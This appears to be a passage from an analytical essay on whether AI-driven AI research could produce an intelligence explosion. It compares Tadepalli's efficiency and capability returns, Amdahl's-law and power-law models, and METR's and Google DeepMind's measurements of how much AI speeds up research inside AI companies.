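Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do. He was dissatisfied with models that count researchers in interchangeable units. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

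He holds the number of staff and chips fixed, so better AI can help in only two ways. It can do a larger share of the tasks, which he calls capability, or it can do more work per chip on tasks it can already do, which he calls efficiency. Progress keeps accelerating only if both of these returns are above 1:

Efficiency return = λη / β

Capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

When AI technology improves by 1%, each chip does η% more work and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ%. Ideas get harder to find at a rate set by β, and λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1.

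Both conditions are necessary because the total labour of people and AI limits research output, and so do the tasks that only humans can do. Better efficiency raises only the first limit, and better capability raises only the second.

Each return is analogous to Forethought's returns parameter. The efficiency return is the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research doubles, and the capability return is the number of times the human ceiling doubles. If either AI labour or the human ceiling rises too slowly, the difficulty of finding new ideas eventually grows faster than research output.

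### What the estimates use

Tadepalli measured efficiency growth by combining four estimates of how quickly developers reduce the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance, giving half the weight to the falling price of running openly available models. By this measure, efficiency grew about 2.5x a year, while staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4x a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth rates is 1.07.

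Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli used METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributed 46% of that growth to software. He then used the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate how research work is divided between short and long tasks. On this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

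Software progress alone would then shrink the human-only share by about 69% a year. At the rate staff were growing, a fall of 28% a year would have been enough to meet the capability condition. The return is 3.45.

Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges of published estimates.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations in which it is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
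| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are weak and mostly come from a time when AI did little of the research. Efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80% of simulations. He therefore suggests that policymakers who want to slow AI progress limit efficiency gains first.

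One weakness of the capability estimate is that its spread of task lengths comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Another is that it assumes AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, so a manager's five-minute approval would count as automated even if a company rule reserves it for the manager.

An explosion with an efficiency return of 1.07 would also be very mild. If human tasks did not slow research, a thousandfold increase in AI labour would make software improve at most 1.6 times as fast, because ideas would become harder to find almost as quickly as AI labour grew. With a return of 2, the same increase could make software improve about 32 times as fast. Both cases count as explosions in Tadepalli's simulations.

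### Why task elasticity has so little effect

Tadepalli calculated how much learning the exact values of different inputs would reduce uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs. Learning efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty, and learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% depends on how efficiency progress combines with the other inputs. Among those other inputs, growth in research staff accounts for 11% of the total uncertainty and the task elasticity for only 2%.

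The elasticity has little effect because it enters only the capability condition, which usually holds with room to spare. With his other central estimates, the capability return is about 1.35/(1 − σ):

| Task elasticity | Capability return | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35 | 1.07 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.07 |
| 0.61 | 3.45 | 1.07 |
| 0.83 | 7.9 | 1.07 |

Even when tasks combine in fixed proportions, the human-only share shrinks quickly enough. The elasticity would matter more if research contained more very long tasks. At the low end of Tadepalli's range for the spread of task lengths, the capability return is below 1 when the elasticity is below about 0.47.

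The 2% also concerns only whether progress eventually keeps accelerating. Elasticity can still greatly affect how fast research goes in the meantime, as in the earlier example with a 10% human-only share.

### What the model leaves out

The chips in Tadepalli's model only run AI researchers. He leaves out the computing power those researchers need for experiments, and says the model cannot show whether a shortage of it would prevent an explosion.

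A rough calculation suggests that it could. It uses Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds for experiment compute, with an elasticity of 1, and their estimate that spending on compute was growing 3.7x a year, and it assumes that experiment compute then stops growing. Much of past progress came from the growing supply of experiments, and extra AI labour has only a third of its former effect. The efficiency return therefore drops from 1.07 to about 0.27 and the capability return from 3.45 to about 0.86, so neither condition holds.

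That may be too pessimistic, since better algorithms can let a company run more experiments on the same chips, as Davidson argues. The model also includes little benefit from AI becoming better than the best people. Superhuman research taste counts only as an efficiency gain on the tasks where AI uses it, whereas in the AI Futures Model it multiplies the value of all research.

### A permanent floor under the human share

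In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the work, but their share keeps shrinking towards zero. The model therefore does not cover a rule that reserves a fixed share of research for people. Tadepalli does not discuss such a rule, but its effect follows from his equations.

If the human-only share can never fall below some minimum, the ceiling on research output stops rising. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so with a fixed number of staff the capability condition must eventually fail, and acceleration ends even if AI labour becomes unlimited.

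How soon it ends is a separate question. Suppose AI has learned to do 99% of research work and people must always do the remaining 1%. The table shows the effect of increasing AI labour, assuming that researchers do not duplicate one another's work. The last three columns give the percentage rate at which AI efficiency improves, relative to the rate in the first row.

| AI labour compared with staff | Research output, σ = 0.61 | Pace with an efficiency return of 1.07, σ = 0.61 | Pace with an efficiency return of 2, σ = 0.61 | Pace with an efficiency return of 2, σ = 0 |
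|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100x | 100x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000x | 960x | 1.1 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 10,000x | 7,800x | 1.0 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| 100,000x | 39,000x | 0.6 | 12 | 0.03 |
| 1 million x | 92,000x | 0.2 | 9.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 million x | 120,000x | 0.03 | 3.8 | 0.003 |

With an efficiency return of 2 and GATE's elasticity of 0.61, progress still accelerates until AI labour is roughly 100,000 times that of the staff. By then, research output is 39,000 times what the staff could produce alone. A floor of 1% would eventually stop this acceleration, but only after enormous changes.

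With fixed proportions, progress slows as soon as AI labour exceeds 100 times the staff's labour. The elasticity therefore matters a great deal once a rule reserves some work for people, although it accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty when people's share of the work can keep shrinking. At Tadepalli's central efficiency return of 1.07, the pace of progress rises by only about a tenth before it falls.

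A company could raise the ceiling by hiring. Doubling the staff would double the ceiling, but only if the new staff can share the work reserved for humans. They could not share the ten-day committee review, and neither GATE nor Tadepalli's model can represent such a review without an added delay.

### Whether automation can outrun the drag

Several economists have asked whether AI could take over tasks quickly enough that the remaining human steps don't hold back progress. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, conclude that it could. Their model covers several kinds of research and the rest of the economy. Progress in one field helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks elsewhere, growth becomes infinite within six years.

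The simulation leaves out bottlenecks from human tasks. In their column on the same research, Davidson and colleagues call the drag from these bottlenecks "endogenous dampening". As AI workers become more plentiful, each 1% increase in their number raises output by less, and growth trails off unless AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

Tadepalli's capability condition sets a numerical threshold for "fast enough" in AI research, and his estimates easily meet it. But in his model, an explosion also requires AI labour to grow from efficiency gains alone. In Davidson and colleagues' model, a richer economy can also pay for more research, which makes an explosion easier to sustain but also makes it depend on how quickly people can build factories and data centres. More money would not help with a step that the law requires a person to perform.

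In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, first released in July 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research effort a company gets when its AI becomes slightly more capable, instead of modelling individual tasks. A human bottleneck would reduce this gain, because better AI would help with only part of the work.

One estimate uses a capability index from Epoch AI, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Past data suggest that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year, and that efficiency gains raise the index at a known rate. Based on these figures, the estimate is that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point increased research productivity by at least 15%.

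The actual gain appears to be smaller. Anthropic's staff reported a 4x uplift after Claude had improved by about 16 points, or 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the 4x very likely too high. Even if it were right, it would imply only about 5% per point for algorithmic progress under Redwood Research's formula.

But these are averages since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. If it had risen linearly from zero and averaged 9%, the gain from each of the latest points would be about 17%, just above the threshold. With the 5% average, it would be about 10%. We therefore can't tell from the averages whether the feedback was strong enough by the time they wrote.

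Their main model does not specify how fast AI must take over tasks. They leave for later work which tasks companies will choose to automate and how those choices will change the gain per point. The model can therefore capture the slowdown from human tasks once it appears in the data, but it cannot predict whether automation will be fast enough to offset it.

They do show how a bottleneck could turn an acceleration into a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training a model requires two processes, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If that process uses 90% of the computing power, making it perfectly efficient would raise overall efficiency at most tenfold. This is Amdahl's law applied to computing power instead of time. AI would have to start improving the other process before progress could continue at the same rate.

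In a METR note, two of the paper's co-authors call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

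## Measured speedups inside AI companies

Takeoff models require an estimate of how much AI already speeds up AI research. In the autumn of 2026, reports on two leading companies seemed to conflict. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The Anthropic figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent just over eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development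 amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

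The main public evidence is a benchmark score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied the assumed spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

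The result also depends on models that Anthropic never released. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that results from the public models alone could reflect a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in the trend. The later internal models make a lasting change more likely, but METR did not test them itself and relied on Anthropic's scores.

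Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4x. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make some of the acceleration a correction, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it was.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. If the 80% figure is right, AI made progress 1.7 times as fast if the effects of the different causes multiply, or 1.8 times as fast if they add.

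Outsiders cannot check that attribution because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have been the most direct measure of what the extra labour was achieving. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety work.

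Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In a report published in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The central estimate in the private version was just under two, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. But these figures and METR's main estimate all rely on Anthropic's internal data, so they can't independently confirm one another.

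### People and bottlenecks at Anthropic

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding in the assessment for anyone applying Amdahl's law, but it is also one of the hardest to judge because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

A bottleneck can also be hard to see at a 2x speedup. In the earlier committee example, the ten-day review takes up 11% of the cycle when everything else is twice as fast, so an evaluator could reasonably call it a minor delay. When everything else is ten times as fast, the review takes up 37% of the cycle.

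People were still doing much of the work at Anthropic. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". Most of the speedup therefore came from AI helping people. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments when coding an idea took a day or two, but now test far more ideas.

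The measured speedup puts an upper limit on the share of work that AI can't speed up. In Amdahl's formula, an overall speedup of 1.7x is possible only if that work took at most 1/1.7, or 59%, of the original time. A 1.7x speedup is also consistent with any smaller share. The company would already have reached its maximum speedup if the share were 59%, but could eventually work up to 20 times as fast as it did before AI if the share were 5%.

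Anthropic has started to work around the bottleneck it named, human review of code. Claude now reviews each proposed change before it can enter the codebase. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Its engineers had missed those bugs, so the test shows that Claude can add to human review. The test didn't measure how many of the bugs that people catch would get past Claude, which Anthropic would need to know before removing the human reviewers.

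### Google DeepMind's report

Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). AI was automating some components, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, yet about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

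The 88% counts the changes that involve a person, not the time the person spends on them, so it is not the human share in Amdahl's law. If the other 12% of changes took no time and nothing else got faster, coding would go only 1.14 times as fast. But a change that used to take an engineer a whole day and now takes ten minutes of steering still counts towards the 88%, even though the engineer's part is nearly 50 times faster. Google's staff could therefore have a large labour uplift in coding while the lab's overall progress stayed on trend, as one would expect if experiments limited the pace of progress.

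Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, put more weight on AI's role in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been referring to more recent work than the October report covered. He may also have used a looser standard, since AI could contribute a lot to a lab's gains without changing the trend much.

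Anthropic may be further ahead in using AI for research. But the two results come from different indices. METR's figure of 1.4x with all developers included is also about midway between no speedup and the 1.9x for Anthropic alone. Some of the apparent gap between the companies could therefore come from differences in how progress is measured.

### What staff report about themselves

Surveys measure something closer to labour uplift. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company found this plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. By October, staff in informal emoji polls put their speedup at about 12x on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already written in May that an earlier Anthropic survey gave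 little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the way the company framed it.

Outside estimates for the spring were lower. Every model Kwa tried put labour uplift above 2x, if each line of code was as good and concise as before. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed about 1.55x when Anthropic published its 4x. His formula converts that to overall progress about 1.18 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. METR's estimate was much higher. If it is right, either labour uplift was well above 1.55x by October, or something other than labour accounts for more of the acceleration than METR thinks.

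METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in more detail between February and April, asking separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working 3x as fast with AI but producing only 1.4x to 2x as much value. Part of the gap probably comes from low-value work, such as an interactive dashboard that would not have been worth building without AI.

If Anthropic's 4x measured speed rather than value, and value lagged behind speed in the same proportion, the gain in value would be between 1.9x and 2.7x. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by asking about projects that staff would have worked on regardless, but METR suspects that people answering such questions may instead think of the tasks they do now.

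The survey also suggests that people don't make the distinctions that the models depend on. METR asked respondents how many copies of themselves without AI would replace them, and how much longer equally valuable work would have taken without AI. Extra staff are worth less than extra speed, so the answers to the first question should have been larger, but they were not clearly so. Selection was another problem, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of 10x or more. METR could examine public work from two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain in value.

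### METR's controlled study

METR's first controlled trial, in early 2025, measured the effect of AI tools without relying on people's impressions. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with the tools, and they had overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first (METR 2026). The developers listed more than 800 tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. These are speedups of 1.2x and 1.04x, but both confidence intervals include zero effect.

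METR believes the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

This kind of selection can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has eight ordinary tasks that each take 5 hours without AI and 4.5 hours with it, and two other tasks that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40, a 2x speedup. If the developer submits only the ordinary tasks, the trial would measure a reduction from 40 hours to 36, a speedup of only 1.11x.

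But counting the two long tasks in full could exaggerate the benefit, because the developer might never have spent 40 hours on them without AI. A better trial would have to record each task's value as well as how long it took. METR also found that time had become harder to record, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

### One data point and several ceilings

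Doubling overall progress would take a labour uplift of about 40x, 8x or 5x, depending on which of the earlier estimates is right. Each is one point on a curve relating labour uplift to progress. To predict the effect of a much larger uplift, we also need to know the curve's shape.

One option is Amdahl's law. If an uplift of U doubles progress, then 2 = 1/((1 − p) + p/U), and so

p = 0.5 / (1 − 1/U)

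At U = 8, p is 57%, and the ceiling is 1/0.43, or 2.3x. Another option is a power law, in which progress equals labour uplift raised to a fixed power. If an 8x uplift doubles progress, the power must be one third, because the cube root of 8 is 2. A 1,000x uplift then makes progress ten times as fast, and the speedup has no ceiling.

The table applies both curves to the three estimates, first for the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in October and then for 1,000x.

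| Uplift that doubles progress | Amdahl's law, 12x uplift | Power law, 12x uplift | Amdahl's law, 1,000x uplift | Power law, 1,000x uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40x (implied by Anthropic) | 1.9x | 1.6x | 2.1x | 3.7x |
| 8x (AI Futures Project, as Greenblatt reads it) | 2.1x | 2.3x | 2.3x | 10x |
| 5x (Greenblatt) | 2.3x | 2.9x | 2.7x | 20x |

At 12x, all six results lie between 1.6x and 2.9x, within METR's plausible range of 1.3x to 3x. If a fifth of the acceleration had other causes, the range due to AI would be about 1.2x to 2.6x, and only the 2.9x result would fall outside it. So even if the staff's 12x estimate were exact, it would be hard to distinguish these curves using METR's measurement, although they differ by a factor of ten at 1,000x.

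In this use, Amdahl's formula is the CES function for labour and computing power with an elasticity of 0.5, and the power law is the same function with an elasticity of 1. Elasticities in between give intermediate results. If the elasticity is 0.83, the low end of Davidson's preferred range, and an 8x uplift is needed to double the pace of progress, a 1,000x uplift speeds up progress 5.3x. The maximum speedup is about 11x, however large the uplift.

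METR's finding about bottlenecks is some evidence against the Amdahl curves. If a labour uplift of 8x doubles progress and the uplift is already 12x, Amdahl's law puts progress at 2.1x, close to the ceiling of 2.3x. Anthropic's acceleration should then soon stall, but METR saw no sign of that. The true labour uplift could also be well below 12x, which would leave Anthropic further from the ceiling. If it were 4x, the same curve would put progress at 1.75x.

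Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace of progress would take a 40x uplift from AI is harder to defend than it was in the spring. The company had then observed an uplift of about 4x. By October, staff reported about 12x, and the pace of progress had already roughly doubled. If the 12x is accurate, the 40x estimate is still compatible with the data under a power law, which predicts a 1.6x speedup, close to the 1.7x or 1.8x attributable to AI in METR's figures. If staff overstated the uplift by a factor of two, the predicted speedup falls to 1.4x.

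Later measurements could help show whether progress follows Amdahl's law or the power law. If an 8x labour uplift doubles progress, raising the uplift from 12x to 100x would increase progress only from 2.1x to 2.3x under Amdahl's law, but from 2.3x to 4.6x under the power law. METR's method could probably detect that difference, unless AI's tasks had become too easy to measure further gains. METR already notes that Anthropic's models are getting close to the top scores on many benchmarks.

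### The growth of computing power

These curves assume that AI changes only labour, but companies also keep adding chips. Larger training runs provide about a third of overall progress in Greenblatt's formula. The formula adds this to the progress from better algorithms, so it is not a bottleneck in Amdahl's sense. Faster algorithmic progress could raise the total without limit even if training runs grew no faster than before.

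Greenblatt's full formula gives progress about 30 times as fast for a labour uplift of 1,000x, compared with 20 times as fast under the simple power law in the table. But he proposed the formula's exponents for changes of less than about 30x, and thinks the relationship might be quite different beyond that. For a labour uplift of 30x, the formula gives progress 4.7 times as fast.

A bigger complication for METR's result is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute used for experiments. If Anthropic also gave its more productive researchers proportionally more chips, as Tadepalli expects, AI's share of the acceleration would be below 50%. With Greenblatt's exponents, labour contributes 55% of the combined effect when labour and compute grow equally, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

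With more chips, doubling progress would also take much less labour uplift. Algorithms have to improve about 2.5 times as fast to double overall progress, which takes a labour uplift of about 5.3x if experiment compute stays on its usual trend. If experiment compute also rises to 2.5 times that trend, a labour uplift of 2.5x is enough. In that case, Anthropic's researchers could be sped up much less than they believe.

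Tadepalli argues mainly from what a company in Anthropic's position would have good reason to do. Outsiders could not separate the effect of AI labour from that of extra chips without knowing how quickly Anthropic's experiment compute had grown.
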